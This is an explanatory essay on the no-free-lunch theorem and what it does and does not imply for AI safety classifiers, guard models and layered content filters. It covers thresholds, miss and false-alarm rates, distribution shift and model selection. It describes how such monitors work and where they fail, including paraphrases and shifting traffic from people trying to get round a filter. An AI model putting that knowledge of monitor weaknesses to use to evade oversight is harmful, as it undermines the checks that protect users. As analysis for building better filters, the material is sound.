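# The no-free-lunch theorem, safety classifiers and layered content filters

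## Safety classifiers, deployment distributions and layered filters

A safety classifier, or guard model, is a model that reads a user's prompt, a chatbot's reply, or both, and decides whether the content breaks a policy, meaning the written rules that define harmful content in a given deployment. AI companies run these classifiers alongside their chatbots because chatbots trained to refuse harmful requests still answer some of them. According to the no-free-lunch theorem, all learning algorithms perform equally well on average over all possible problems. This seems to suggest that no single classifier can be best for schoolchildren, security researchers and novelists who all use the same company's chatbot, and that the company should therefore stack several filters. Whether either step holds depends largely on what "best" means and on how the three groups' messages differ.

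The groups need different things. *Generative AI*, the UK government's product safety standards for schools in England, updated in January 2026, calls for filtering that adjusts to risk, age and the user's needs. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) introduced separate written policies for teenage users. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Releases Prompt-Based Safety Policies For Teens* (2026) lists romantic or violent roleplay as one of the six areas they cover. ChatGPT also restricts gore and sexual, romantic or violent roleplay on any account that its age model estimates belongs to someone under 18, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction*.

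Much of that is ordinary material for a crime novelist. A writer on OpenAI's forum complained, in *Critiques on Moderation Policy for Fiction Writing*, that ChatGPT forces mature stories into child-safe tones. One complaint doesn't show how often this happens, but a filter tuned for a classroom would plausibly cause it.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives a cleaner example, from security research. A user asks for a working exploit for a published software flaw, with documentation. Under the default settings of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's system flags the chat as a possible cybersecurity risk, but GPT-5.5 writes the exploit when the same request, word for word, comes from a defender whom OpenAI has vetted.

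### From text to score to decision

*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) surveys defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get round a chatbot's safety measures. It defines a guardrail as a function that takes a prompt, a reply or the language model's internal features and returns either "allow" or "block".

Most classifiers reach that answer by calculating a score. OpenAI's moderation service, for example, scores content from 0 to 1 for each category of harm, such as violence or harassment. A higher score means more confidence that the category applies. In the documentation, a frame from a war film scores above 0.8 for violence. The service also returns a yes-or-no flag, but OpenAI advises developers to use the scores as signals for their own policy, not as an automatic decision to block. This is sensible, since a primary school and a film forum would want to treat an image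 with that score differently.

The threshold is the score above which a classifier flags an item. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, write the step from score to decision as a formula. Their classifier is a probe, meaning a small classifier that reads the internal activations of the language model it monitors:

$$f_p(S,\tau) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \sigma(f_p(X)+b) > \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

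Here $S$ is the text, $X$ the activations that the language model produces while reading it, $f_p(X)$ the probe's raw output and $b$ a constant. The function $\sigma$ maps the result into the range from 0 to 1, and $\tau$ is the threshold. Training sets $f_p$ and $b$, but the threshold is chosen separately and can be changed without retraining. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026) describes a filter for prompts in Bangla that has two settings for one trained model. In the paper's experiments, the filter refuses a prompt once the "unsafe" score reaches 0.43, and passes a prompt to review if no label gets a probability above 0.55. The second setting, for deployments that should catch more unsafe prompts, refuses at 0.35.

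Sandoval and Topcu (2026) point out in *Regime-Conditional Verification* that when a classifier wrongly labels an item "safe", it has always missed a violation, and when it wrongly labels one "unsafe", it has always stopped a harmless item. The miss rate, or false negative rate, is the share of harmful items that a filter lets through. The false alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of harmless items that it flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging reduces the miss rate but raises the false alarm rate. Kramár and colleagues wanted to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, which read very much like requests for help defending against them. They chose thresholds that minimised a weighted combination of the two rates, with the heaviest weight on false alarms over benign traffic.

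Neither rate depends on how much harm there is in the traffic. That quantity is the base rate, the share of all traffic that is harmful. Write $\pi$ for the base rate, $m$ for the miss rate and $a$ for the false alarm rate, and the classifier's overall error is

$$R = \pi m + (1-\pi)a.$$

Suppose a classifier misses 10% of harmful messages and flags 1% of harmless ones. In a million messages of which 1,000 are harmful, it catches 900 and flags 9,990 harmless ones, so about 8 flags in 100 are right. In a million messages of which 100,000 are harmful, the same classifier at the same threshold catches 90,000 and flags 9,000 harmless ones, so about 91 flags in 100 are right.

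All of these figures depend on which labels count as correct, and the policy determines that. The classifier may not have been given the policy itself. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the traditional method, in which people label thousands of examples according to a policy and the classifier has to infer the rules from what the harmful examples have in common. A company that uses an off-the-shelf classifier of this kind is therefore also using rules that someone else wrote.

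Sandoval and Topcu added a policy clause that makes it a violation for an assistant to agree to help with a harmful request, even if the reply contains nothing explicitly harmful. Two of their three classifiers, Llama-Guard-3 and Beaver, had not been trained on such a clause. On one dataset, these two caught violations of it about twelve percentage points less often than violations of the clauses they had been trained on. WildGuard, which had been trained on the new clause, caught 91% of the violations.

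### The deployment distribution and how it changes

The deployment distribution is the joint probability of texts and their correct labels in the traffic a classifier receives. It gives how often each text appears and how often "harmful" is its correct label. Developers tune a classifier on one distribution and run it on another, hoping the two are similar. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) describes this as an assumption that future inputs will resemble the calibration data.

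Any difference between the two is distribution shift. *Shift Happens* (2021) defines it as any change in the joint distribution of inputs $x$ and labels $y$, and there are two ways to split that joint distribution into parts:

$$P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x) = P(y)\,P(x \mid y).$$

In each standard kind of distribution shift, one factor of the joint distribution of inputs and labels changes while the other stays fixed. *DriftGuard* (2026), a paper on moderating toxic content, uses the usual names: covariate shift, label shift and concept shift (or drift).

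Suppose the company signs up a university's computer security department. Prompts full of code, once rare, are now common, but every prompt keeps the label it had before. Only the mix of texts, $P(x)$, has changed, which is called covariate shift. This is often harmful because a classifier may do poorly on texts that it seldom saw in training. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives the example of a model trained on photographs of cats and dogs that then has to classify cartoons of them. Kramár and colleagues found a version of this problem with their probes, where those trained on short prompts did badly on long ones.

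Now suppose somebody recommends the chatbot on a forum for malware authors. The kinds of harmful requests stay the same, but they go from one message in a thousand to one in fifty. The base rate $P(y)$ has changed, while harmful texts and harmless texts each look the same as before. Statisticians call this label shift, although no text needs a new label. The textbook compares it to a disease that becomes more common while its symptoms stay the same.

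Concept shift occurs when the correct label for a given text, $P(y \mid x)$, changes. Suppose the company launches an edition for children under 13 with stricter rules. A knife fight scene that the adult policy allows may now break the rules. The label would change even if the children typed exactly what the adults type. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a guard model with a third label, "controversial", between "safe" and "unsafe", for content whose harmfulness depends on context or on which policy applies.

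Concept shift is the hardest kind of distribution shift to handle. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives the extreme case, in which the inputs stay the same and every label flips. This looks identical to no change if one sees only the inputs, so no one can learn a classifier that is robust to it without some assumption about how the old and new distributions relate. *Available Guardrails* (2026) reports similar evidence from a system that may abstain when it is unsure. When the share of out-of-scope requests rose to 30%, the system's precision fell to 0.753. Reweighting for the new base rate raised precision to 0.935, but the system then covered only 45.5% of the traffic. When the correct outcomes changed and the inputs did not, the inputs held no information from which to make a correction. Fresh labels helped when the change was small, but again greatly reduced coverage. With a change of 10%,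 recalibration led the system to abstain on everything.

The base rate and the mix of texts are less separate than the names suggest. Let $p_1(x)$ be the probability of a text among harmful items and $p_0(x)$ its probability among harmless ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a given text is harmful is

$$P(\text{harmful} \mid x) = \frac{\pi\,p_1(x)}{\pi\,p_1(x) + (1-\pi)\,p_0(x)}.$$

If the text alone determines the label under the policy, no text occurs in both groups. For any given text, either $p_1(x)$ or $p_0(x)$ is zero, so the chance that it is harmful is 0 or 1 whatever the base rate, and a change in the base rate only changes the mix of texts. But if attackers and defenders sometimes send the same words, as with the exploit request, a higher base rate makes every such request more likely to be harmful.

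These differences can exist between groups of users as well as over time. Schoolchildren, security researchers and novelists using a classifier at the same moment produce three deployment distributions, which can differ from one another in all of these ways at once.

### Learning algorithms and the classifiers they produce

A learning algorithm is a procedure that turns labelled examples into a classifier. The classifier is a fixed function from texts to scores, and it learns nothing further unless somebody trains it again. Confusing the two is easy and causes serious errors here, because the no-free-lunch theorem is about learning algorithms and the company's question is about a classifier.

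The same algorithm can produce different classifiers. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes models that were fine-tuned in the same way on different proportions of safe and unsafe examples and disagreed about borderline texts. The proportions clearly matter, but the report is inconsistent about the direction of the effect. In one passage, extra safe examples make a model more permissive, while in the description of the training pipeline just after it, they produce the stricter model. Classifiers can also differ when trained on the same data. Kramár and colleagues trained probes from many random starting points and found that they varied enough to make selecting the good ones worthwhile.

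A learning algorithm has its own inductive bias, the assumptions that determine which generalisation it selects among those that fit the data equally well. Two algorithms can learn from the same labelled messages, classify all of them identically and still classify a new message differently.

So the company might find that one algorithm is the best available for all three groups, and use it to train three different classifiers, one on each group's data. It would then be true that no single classifier is best for everyone, but false that no single algorithm is, so proving one claim does not prove the other.

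Some newer systems, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, take in a written policy together with the content and reason about whether the content breaks that policy. A video game forum can supply rules about posts that discuss cheating, and a review site can supply rules about fake reviews. Each policy in effect yields a different classifier, with no retraining. However, OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard.

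### Three meanings of "best"

The error of classifier $h$ on deployment distribution $D$, written $R_D(h)$, is the probability that $h$ gives the wrong label to an item from $D$. Each classifier has one error for schoolchildren, one for security researchers and one for novelists, and the company can combine these three numbers in more than one way to rank the classifiers.

Domination is the most demanding standard. Classifier $h$ dominates classifier $g$ if $R_D(h) \le R_D(g)$ on every distribution considered, and $R_D(h) < R_D(g)$ on at least one. A classifier that dominates all its rivals is clearly the best, since no group of users would be better off with another.

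A company could settle for the lowest average error, $\sum_D w_D R_D(h)$, where it chooses weights $w_D$ that add up to 1. If the weights are the groups' shares of the traffic, the average is the error on all the company's traffic, and a group that sends 2% of the messages hardly affects it. If that group is the schoolchildren, the company may prefer to look for the lowest worst-case error, $\max_D R_D(h)$, which is a classifier's error on the group it serves worst, however small that group is.

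These criteria give different results on real data. The largest Qwen3Guard model has a strict setting that treats "controversial" texts as unsafe and a loose setting that treats them as safe. The table gives the F1 scores for both settings on prompts from two public test sets, ToxicChat and Aegis. F1 combines precision with the share of harmful items caught, and higher is better. ToxicChat's annotators were fairly permissive, while Aegis's were stricter. The last two columns are calculated from the published scores.

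| Setting | ToxicChat | Aegis | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 68.9 | 91.4 | 80.2 | 68.9 |
| Loose | 82.8 | 76.0 | 79.4 | 76.0 |

The strict setting has the better average, but the loose setting has the better worst case. The strict setting's lead is also fragile because it depends on equal weights. If ToxicChat gets more than about 53% of the weight, the loose setting has the better average.

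In any finite list of candidates, some classifier has the lowest average error and some classifier has the lowest worst-case error, ties aside, but there may be none that dominates the others. So the claim that no single harm detector can be best for every user population can be true only if "best" means that it dominates the others.

A company without a dominating classifier might use a layered filter, which consists of several classifiers and a rule for combining their decisions. The rule may simply block whatever any classifier flags, or it may form a cascade, in which a classifier that needs little compute selects the items that a more compute-intensive one examines. Sandoval and Topcu list stacking filters among a deployer's options, and note that each added filter is a new model with its own policy. An extra layer trained on classroom data could easily make things worse for the novelists.

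## What the no-free-lunch theorem proves

The no-free-lunch theorem for learning dates from the 1990s. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, showed that, loosely speaking, for any two learning algorithms, each makes fewer errors than the other on the same number of possible problems. Schaffer (1994), in *A Conservation Law for Generalization Performance*, had already published a similar result, that good performance in some learning situations always comes with equally bad performance in others.

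A small example illustrates nearly the whole argument. Suppose the company describes each prompt by three yes/no features: whether it contains code, whether it mentions a weapon and whether it asks for instructions. Moderators have labelled six of the eight possible prompts, all as harmless. The two they haven't seen, A (without code) and B (with code), both mention a weapon and ask for instructions.

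There are four ways to label A and B, and the six known labels rule out none of them. A human moderator would probably be suspicious of both prompts because they know what weapons are, but nothing in the six labels supports that suspicion. *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) uses the same construction to predict whether a bowl of oatmeal will be tasty.

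The table gives the share of the two unseen prompts that three different classifiers get wrong under each labelling.

| Correct labels of A and B | Passes both | Passes A, flags B | Flags both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, harmless | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Harmless, harmful | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Harmful, harmless | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Harmful, harmful | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Average | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The remaining classifier, which flags A and passes B, has the same four errors in a different order. So the average is the same whichever learning algorithm the company runs on the six labels.

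### The proof by counting

For the general version, let there be $n$ possible inputs, of which $m$ appear in the training set $T$, with $m < n$. A labelling $f$ assigns "harmful" or "harmless" to every input, so there are $2^n$ labellings. The learning algorithm sees the labels on $T$ only, and from them it produces a classifier $h_f$. The error on unseen inputs is

$$E(f) = \frac{1}{n-m}\sum_{x \notin T} \mathbf{1}[h_f(x) \neq f(x)],$$

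where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The theorem is that for every learning algorithm,

$$\frac{1}{2^n}\sum_f E(f) = \frac{1}{2}.$$

The proof sorts the labellings into groups whose members agree on the whole training set. Each group has $2^{n-m}$ members. The algorithm gets identical data throughout a group, so it produces the same classifier every time. For any unseen input $x$, exactly half of the group's labellings make $x$ harmful and the other half make it harmless, so either output from the classifier is wrong for half of the group. The same is true for every other unseen input and every other group, so the algorithm's error on unseen inputs, averaged over all labellings, is one half. In the example, the 256 labellings of eight prompts fall into 64 groups of four, and the table shows one group.

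In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) do this count for any number of labels. With $k$ labels, $k^{n-m}$ labellings fit the training data, and $k^{n-m-1}$ of them give a particular label to a given unseen input. The average error is therefore $1 - 1/k$, which would be two thirds for a guard model with three labels, such as Qwen3Guard.

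All algorithms have the same spread of results as well as the same average. If there are $u$ unseen inputs, every algorithm gets exactly $j$ of them wrong under $\binom{u}{j}$ of the labellings in a group. With 100 unseen prompts, any algorithm, whether a large neural network or a rule that ignores its training data, makes fewer than 40 mistakes under about 1.8% of the labellings.

### The conditions

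The proof counts errors only on unseen inputs, and the result would fail without that restriction. Suppose all eight prompts are equally common and the company measures error over all of them. An algorithm that memorizes its six labels has an average error of 1/8, while one that gives the opposite answer on those six prompts averages 7/8. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert defends the restriction by arguing that reproducing the training set is usually not the ability anyone wants to measure.

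For long texts, the two ways of measuring error often give nearly the same result, because a new text is seldom an exact copy of an old one. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite a bound for equally likely inputs. With 40 yes/no features and fewer than a million training examples, the two expected errors differ by less than about one in a million. But prompts aren't all equally likely. If users paste the same jailbreak thousands of times, a plain list of known jailbreaks is worth having, and the theorem is not an argument against it.

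The proof also counts every error equally. Wolpert noted in a working paper that for some other measures of error, such as squared error, some algorithms do better than others before anyone has seen any data. Suppose a classifier gives scores between 0 and 1, and its error is the square of the distance from the right answer. A score of 0.5 on every unseen prompt always gives an error of 1/4, while scores of 0 or 1 give an error of 1/2 on average.

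Unequal error weights have the same effect, and they matter more for harm detection. If a false alarm has a loss of 1 and a miss has a loss of 10, flagging an unseen prompt has an average loss of 0.5 over the labellings, and passing it has an average loss of 5. The best policy is then to flag everything unseen. Kramár and colleagues put their heaviest weight on false alarms, and with weights like those the best policy would be to pass everything. So the theorem in its usual form doesn't apply to the measures that developers of safety classifiers often use. But in both cases the best policy follows from the weights alone, so the training data still doesn't help.

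Finally, the average gives every labelling the same weight, but the mix of inputs can be anything. If some prompts are a thousand times as common as others, the error becomes a weighted average of halves, which is still a half. The result also holds if each text has its own probability of being harmful instead of a definite label, as with the exploit request that both attackers and defenders send, provided that the average treats every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely.

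The theorem keeps the deployment distribution's $P(x)$ fixed and averages over every possible $P(y \mid x)$. Schoolchildren and security researchers differ in $P(x)$, but they differ in $P(y \mid x)$ only where the policy or the senders' intentions give the same text different labels, and no one would expect those differences to cover every possible labelling. *For Every Generalization Action, Is There Really an Equal and Opposite Reaction?* accepts that Schaffer's law is true but argues that it is relevant only in a uniformly random universe.

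### Choosing an algorithm by testing it

A company choosing among several learning algorithms would normally use cross-validation. It trains each algorithm on part of the labelled data, tests it on the rest and picks the one with the fewest errors. Wolpert compares this with "anti-cross-validation", which picks the one with the most errors. Both procedures produce a classifier from labelled examples, so both are themselves learning algorithms and the theorem applies to them. Averaged over all labellings, anti-cross-validation therefore works as well as cross-validation. Wolpert concedes that it is hard to construct an actual problem where anti-cross-validation does better, and that every scientist would prefer cross-validation.

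This appears to contradict a standard guarantee. Take $k$ algorithms and $n$ labelled examples, train on half of the examples and choose by the errors on the other half. Sterkenburg and Grünwald prove that the expected error of the chosen classifier is at most

$$\min_i \mathcal{E}_i + \sqrt{\frac{\log k}{n}},$$

where $\mathcal{E}_i$ is the expected error of algorithm $i$ after training on the first half. With ten algorithms and 10,000 examples, the choice is within about 1.5 percentage points of the best candidate. The guarantee assumes that future traffic comes from the same distribution as the examples, but it assumes nothing about what that distribution is.

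Wolpert objects that guarantees of this type hold the unknown labelling fixed and average over training sets, whereas a developer knows the training set but not the labelling. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reconcile the two results differently. When the average gives equal weight to every labelling, the best and worst algorithms on the list can both be expected to have an error very close to 1/2, so picking the best one gains almost nothing. Testing does find roughly the best algorithm on the list, but without some assumption about the labels, nothing guarantees that this algorithm is any good.

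### The textbook version

Many people learn a different theorem under the same name. In *Understanding Machine Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) state it for any two-label learning algorithm and any training set size below half the number of possible inputs. For each such algorithm and size, there is a distribution on which some classifier makes no errors, but the algorithm has a probability of at least 1/7 of producing a classifier with an error of at least 1/8.

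The proof starts from $2m$ equally likely inputs, where $m$ is the number of training examples. At least half of the inputs are then missing from the training set. For any missing input, the possible labellings can be paired so that the two in each pair differ only on that input. Both labellings in a pair produce the same training data, so the algorithm predicts the same label for that input in both cases, and the prediction is right for exactly one of them. Averaged over all labellings, the error on the missing inputs is therefore 1/2. Since these make up at least half of all the inputs, the overall average error is at least 1/4. The algorithm's error must be at least this high for some labelling, and that labelling gives the distribution on which the algorithm fails.

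The fractions 1/8 and 1/7 come from the last step of the proof. Let $p$ be the probability that the error is at least 1/8. The error can never exceed 1, so its expected value is at most $p + (1-p)/8$. The expected value must also be at least 1/4, so $p \ge 1/7$. The lower bound on expected error rises as the training set shrinks relative to the number of inputs. An exercise in the book shows that if there are at least $k$ times as many inputs as examples, some distribution gives the learner an expected error of at least $1/2 - 1/(2k)$, which is 0.495 when $k = 100$. Hirata (2025) published a computer-checked version of the proof in *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning*.

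Another algorithm succeeds where the first one fails, but Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's example is rather trivial. Their algorithm considers only the classifier that happens to be right, so it needs no data. They use it to show that a learner with the right prior knowledge could have solved the problem.

Unlike Wolpert's result, this one counts errors on all inputs, including those in the training set. More importantly, it shows that each algorithm has at least one bad labelling. The proof uses a uniform average only to show that such a labelling exists, so the result doesn't depend on the world picking labellings at random. The conclusion is weaker than Wolpert's because it allows some algorithms to be better than others overall, as long as each fails somewhere. Sterkenburg and Grünwald describe results by the philosopher Gordon Belot on predicting sequences, in which for every method there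 is another that succeeds wherever the first does and in further cases too, so no method is best.

For every algorithm there is a distribution on which it does badly, but a different algorithm may do well on that distribution. Whichever algorithm the company uses, there is therefore some population of users and some set of labels on which that algorithm would fail. That population need not be schoolchildren, security researchers or novelists.

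### Fixed classifiers

A similar result for trained classifiers has a short proof. Suppose classifiers $h$ and $g$ disagree on at least one unseen input that sometimes occurs in the traffic. If the true labels match $h$ on every unseen input, $h$ makes no errors on those inputs and $g$ makes some. If the true labels match $g$ instead, the reverse is true. So neither classifier dominates the other, where dominating means never doing worse under any labelling and doing better under at least one.

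Across all possible labellings, $h$ and $g$ perform equally well. If we reverse a labelling on the inputs where they disagree, $g$ gains whatever lead $h$ had. The labellings therefore form pairs in which the leads cancel out, and each classifier wins under the same number of labellings. For example, if the two disagree about three equally common prompts, there are eight ways to label those prompts, and each classifier comes out ahead in four.

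This proves that no single harm detector is best for every conceivable set of labels, but it proves very little else about harm detectors. Suppose one detector gets 99% of a company's traffic right and another always gives the opposite answer. By the argument above, neither dominates the other. The reversed detector does better under labellings in which bomb recipes are mostly harmless and requests for birthday poems are mostly harmful, and the argument gives these as much weight as the labellings a real policy would produce. Because the argument doesn't rank a good detector above its exact reverse, it is little help to a company deciding which detector to buy or whether it needs more than one.

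The theorem doesn't support stacking filters either. A layered filter takes in a text and returns a decision, so it is also a fixed classifier. Averaged over all labellings, it does no better than any of its own layers. If a company trains and combines the layers by a set procedure, the whole procedure is a single learning algorithm and has the same average error of 1/2.

### Learning from past tasks

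One could reply that the company already has evidence of which labellings are likely. It has moderated other products under other policies, and its classifiers may build on language models trained on a large amount of text.

Ebtekar and colleagues show that the theorem applies to this experience too. Suppose there are $N$ tasks, each with its own labelling of the same $n$ inputs, and the company has learned the complete and correct labelling of the first $m$ tasks. In practice it would see only some of those labels. There are $k^n$ possible labellings for the next task. They prove that $k^{(N-m)n}$ possible histories are consistent with everything so far, and that exactly $k^{(N-m-1)n}$ of these contain any given labelling as the next one. The possible labellings for the next task are therefore as evenly matched as they were at the start.

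The proof reuses the earlier count. If each possible labelling is given a number, the whole series of tasks can be treated as a single function from a task's position in the series to the number of its labelling. Past tasks are then the training inputs of one large learning problem, and the next task is an unseen input. With the eight prompts, each task has one of 256 labellings. After eight of ten tasks, the last two can turn out in 65,536 ways, and each of the 256 possible labellings of the ninth task appears in 256 of them.

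Wolpert illustrates the same point with two professors, Smith and Jones, who each choose a search algorithm for a series of problems. Smith's choices have usually done better, but that record is itself a set of labelled examples. Averaged over all possible continuations, betting that Smith will keep winning does no better than betting that Jones will start to win. A company that buys from whichever vendor's filter did best on last year's traffic is also betting that the past winner will keep winning. That is probably a good bet, but only if next year's traffic resembles last year's in the relevant way.

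Selection does not by itself get round this, although evolution appears to have produced capable learners from organisms that knew next to nothing. Ebtekar and colleagues show this with a toy model. Each creature in an infinite population has a fixed rule that gives a number from 0 to 18 for each number in that range. Each day brings one number, and only the creatures whose rule returns that number unchanged survive. After three days with the numbers 4, 8 and 11, every survivor handles those three correctly. But if the original population contained all possible rules in equal proportions, only one survivor in 19 gets a new number right on the fourth day, the same rate as guessing.

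The result changes if the population starts out uneven. The rule "return the same number" fits the three observations, and so does

$$x + (x-4)(x-8)(x-11),$$

with the answer reduced to its remainder after division by 19. For an input of 0, the first rule gives 0 and the second gives 9. Ebtekar and colleagues argue that in real biology, rules that a simple circuit can compute would have been more common from the beginning, so more of the survivors would have followed the first rule. The population would then do better than chance on the fourth day, because of a bias that was there before the first.

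## Whether the uniform average describes harm detection

Suppose moderators have labelled 10,000 requests for bomb-making instructions, all as harmful. A user then sends one of these requests with a single word replaced by a synonym. The new wording is not in the moderators' data, so exactly half of the possible labellings that fit the data mark it as harmless. Labelling a million other requests would not change that fraction. The no-free-lunch theorem gives all these labellings equal weight, so under its average the reworded request is as likely to be harmless as harmful.

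*No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) illustrates the same objection with the colour of the sky. Even if people have called the sky blue for 1,000 years, the uniform average makes it equally likely to be green or blue tomorrow.

Equal weights imply very confident predictions, even though they may look like the absence of any assumption. Most moderators would expect at least 90 of 100 different paraphrases of known threats to be harmful. Under the uniform average, the chance of that is about 1.5 in 100 million billion, and there is a 96% chance that between 40 and 60 are harmful.

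Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that the uniform average amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, because the chance of guessing a new label correctly stays fifty-fifty however many examples an algorithm has seen. All algorithms perform equally well in such a universe, but only because there is nothing to learn. They also point out that philosophers and statisticians long ago abandoned the idea that ignorance requires us to assign every possibility equal probability. In an early paper, Wolpert made the weaker claim that reasoning alone can't rule out such a universe. That claim is much easier to accept, but it doesn't imply that all algorithms perform equally well in our universe.

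### Copying the nearest label

A very simple learning algorithm is enough to break the tie. It gives each unseen prompt the label of its nearest neighbour, the most similar prompt in the training data. Let $q$ be the probability that an unseen prompt has the same correct label as its nearest neighbour. Copying the neighbour's label then has an error rate of $1-q$, and reversing it has an error rate of $q$.

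If $q = 0.9$, copying gets about 1,000 of 10,000 unseen prompts wrong, and reversing gets about 9,000 wrong. The two rules have the same error rate only at $q = 0.5$, the value that the uniform average implies.

The value of $q$ depends on what counts as similar. In the earlier example with eight possible prompts, moderators had labelled six as harmless, and the two unseen ones both mentioned a weapon and asked for instructions. If similarity means the number of features in common, the nearest labelled prompts have only one of these two features. All were labelled harmless, so the copying rule passes both unseen prompts. A moderator would worry about them because of the combination, which this measure ignores. The choice of measure is therefore a large part of the algorithm's inductive bias.

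### Performance as an inner product

Wolpert has a formula for how an algorithm's bias and the world jointly determine its performance. Let $d$ be the training data, $f$ the true labelling and $h$ the classifier that the algorithm produces. With finitely many labellings and classifiers, the probability of ending up with an error of $c$ on unseen inputs is

$$P(c \mid d) = \sum_{f,h} P(h \mid d)\,P(f \mid d)\,M_{c,d}(f,h).$$

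In the simplest case, $M_{c,d}(f,h)$ is 1 if classifier $h$ has error $c$ when the true labelling is $f$, and 0 otherwise. The term $P(h \mid d)$ describes only the learning algorithm. The term $P(f \mid d)$ is the probability of each true labelling given the data, regardless of the algorithm. The formula is an inner product, which multiplies matching entries of two lists and adds up the results. It gives small errors a high probability when the algorithm favours the labellings that are likely to be true. Wolpert describes such an algorithm as "aligned" with the world.

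For a single unseen prompt, each list has two entries, the probabilities of "harmful" and "harmless". If the nearest neighbour is harmful and $q = 0.9$, the world's list is (0.9, 0.1). An algorithm that always copies the neighbour's label has the list (1, 0), so it is right with probability $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.9$. An algorithm that copies the label with probability 0.9 and otherwise gives the opposite label has the same list as the world, but it is right with probability only $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$. The best algorithm always chooses the likelier label.

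The table gives the chance of a right answer in three possible worlds.

| Rule | $q = 0.9$ | $q = 0.5$ | $q = 0.1$ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always copy | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Copy nine times in ten | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Always reverse | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

The middle column shows the no-free-lunch theorem for one prompt. The world's list there is (0.5, 0.5), so its inner product with any list that sums to 1 is 0.5.

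### Wolpert's reply

The theorem can't be dismissed just because the real world is not uniform. Wolpert agrees that it probably isn't, and takes this to be why some algorithms do better in practice, but he denies that this helps anyone choose an algorithm. Rejecting the uniform average removes only the middle column of the table. Copying is excellent in the left column and terrible in the right, so someone who wants to use the copying rule has to show that the world is like the left column.

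Wolpert also applies the argument to probability distributions over labellings. If every possible distribution gets equal weight, each labelling has the same probability on average, because none has a special place in the collection. The result is the uniform average again, so all algorithms tie again. He proves this for search algorithms, and according to Sterkenburg and Grünwald he had drawn the same conclusion for learning in 1996. On this view, critics can't set the uniform distribution aside as an unusual case, because it is the average of all the alternatives, and for every alternative that favours one algorithm there are others that favour its rival.

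Under some non-uniform distributions, all algorithms still have the same average error. Suppose a fair coin toss, unrelated to the training data, decides whether the unseen prompts are all harmful or all harmless. This distribution is far from uniform, since only two of the labellings that fit the data have any probability. But a classifier that gets a share $e$ of the unseen prompts wrong in one case gets $1-e$ wrong in the other, so every algorithm has an average error of one half.

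Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that the argument about distributions has the same weakness as the original, because it relies on equal weights over all distributions and nobody has justified those either. They also doubt that it makes sense to speak of an objective probability distribution from which the universe draws learning problems. In their view, Wolpert has to justify the uniform average before anyone else has to justify rejecting it.

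This seems right as an objection to the claim that all algorithms are equal. But it doesn't show that any particular algorithm is good, so Wolpert's demand still applies to anyone who wants to deploy one. A fairly good answer for the copying rule is that harm labels come from a written policy, policies are about what texts mean, and a paraphrase keeps most of the meaning. That is a reason to expect a high $q$ for paraphrases, provided that the measure of similarity follows meaning. This reason is specific to moderation and has no bearing on whether copying the nearest label would work in, say, weather forecasting.

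### Justification relative to a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald think that learning normally relies on local reasons of this kind. They draw on the philosopher Elliott Sober's criticism of David Hume. Hume held that all reasoning from past to future needs one assumption, that nature is uniform. "Uniform" here means regular, which is nearly the opposite of a uniform distribution over labellings. Sober replied that each such inference needs some assumption, but not necessarily the same one.

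The no-free-lunch theorem is about algorithms that take only data as input. Many standard algorithms also need a model, meaning a set of candidate classifiers or a prior probability for each candidate. The user supplies the model and therefore the bias. One can then ask whether the algorithm makes good use of whatever model it is given.

Take the method called empirical risk minimisation, which picks the candidate with the fewest errors on the training data. If there are $|\mathcal{F}|$ candidates and $n$ examples, its expected error exceeds that of the best candidate by at most

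$$\sqrt{\frac{\log |\mathcal{F}|}{2n}}.$$

With 1,000 candidate classifiers and 10,000 labelled prompts, picking the candidate with the fewest errors on those prompts gives an expected error within about 1.9 percentage points of the best candidate's. Picking the one with the most errors gives an expected error within about 1.9 points of the worst candidate's. If the candidates' errors range from 5% to 60%, the first method has an expected error of at most 6.9% and the second of at least 58.1%. The first method is better in this clear sense, even though both have an error of one half under the uniform average.

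As with cross-validation, the guarantee is only as useful as the list of candidates. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that the choice of model needs its own justification, which will rest on further assumptions, and that justifying those soon leads out of machine learning and back to Hume's problem of induction. They also admit that method and model are hard to separate in deep learning. Guard models raise this difficulty because they are usually fine-tuned language models, and nobody writes down a short list of classifiers for the training to select from. The guarantee also assumes that the traffic stays the same, but people trying to get round a filter have good reason to change what they send.

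### Simple and accessible rules

A more ambitious answer is a bias that would work almost everywhere. The usual candidate is a preference for simplicity, measured by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given output. A very short program can produce a million ones, but a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly requires a program about as long as the record itself.

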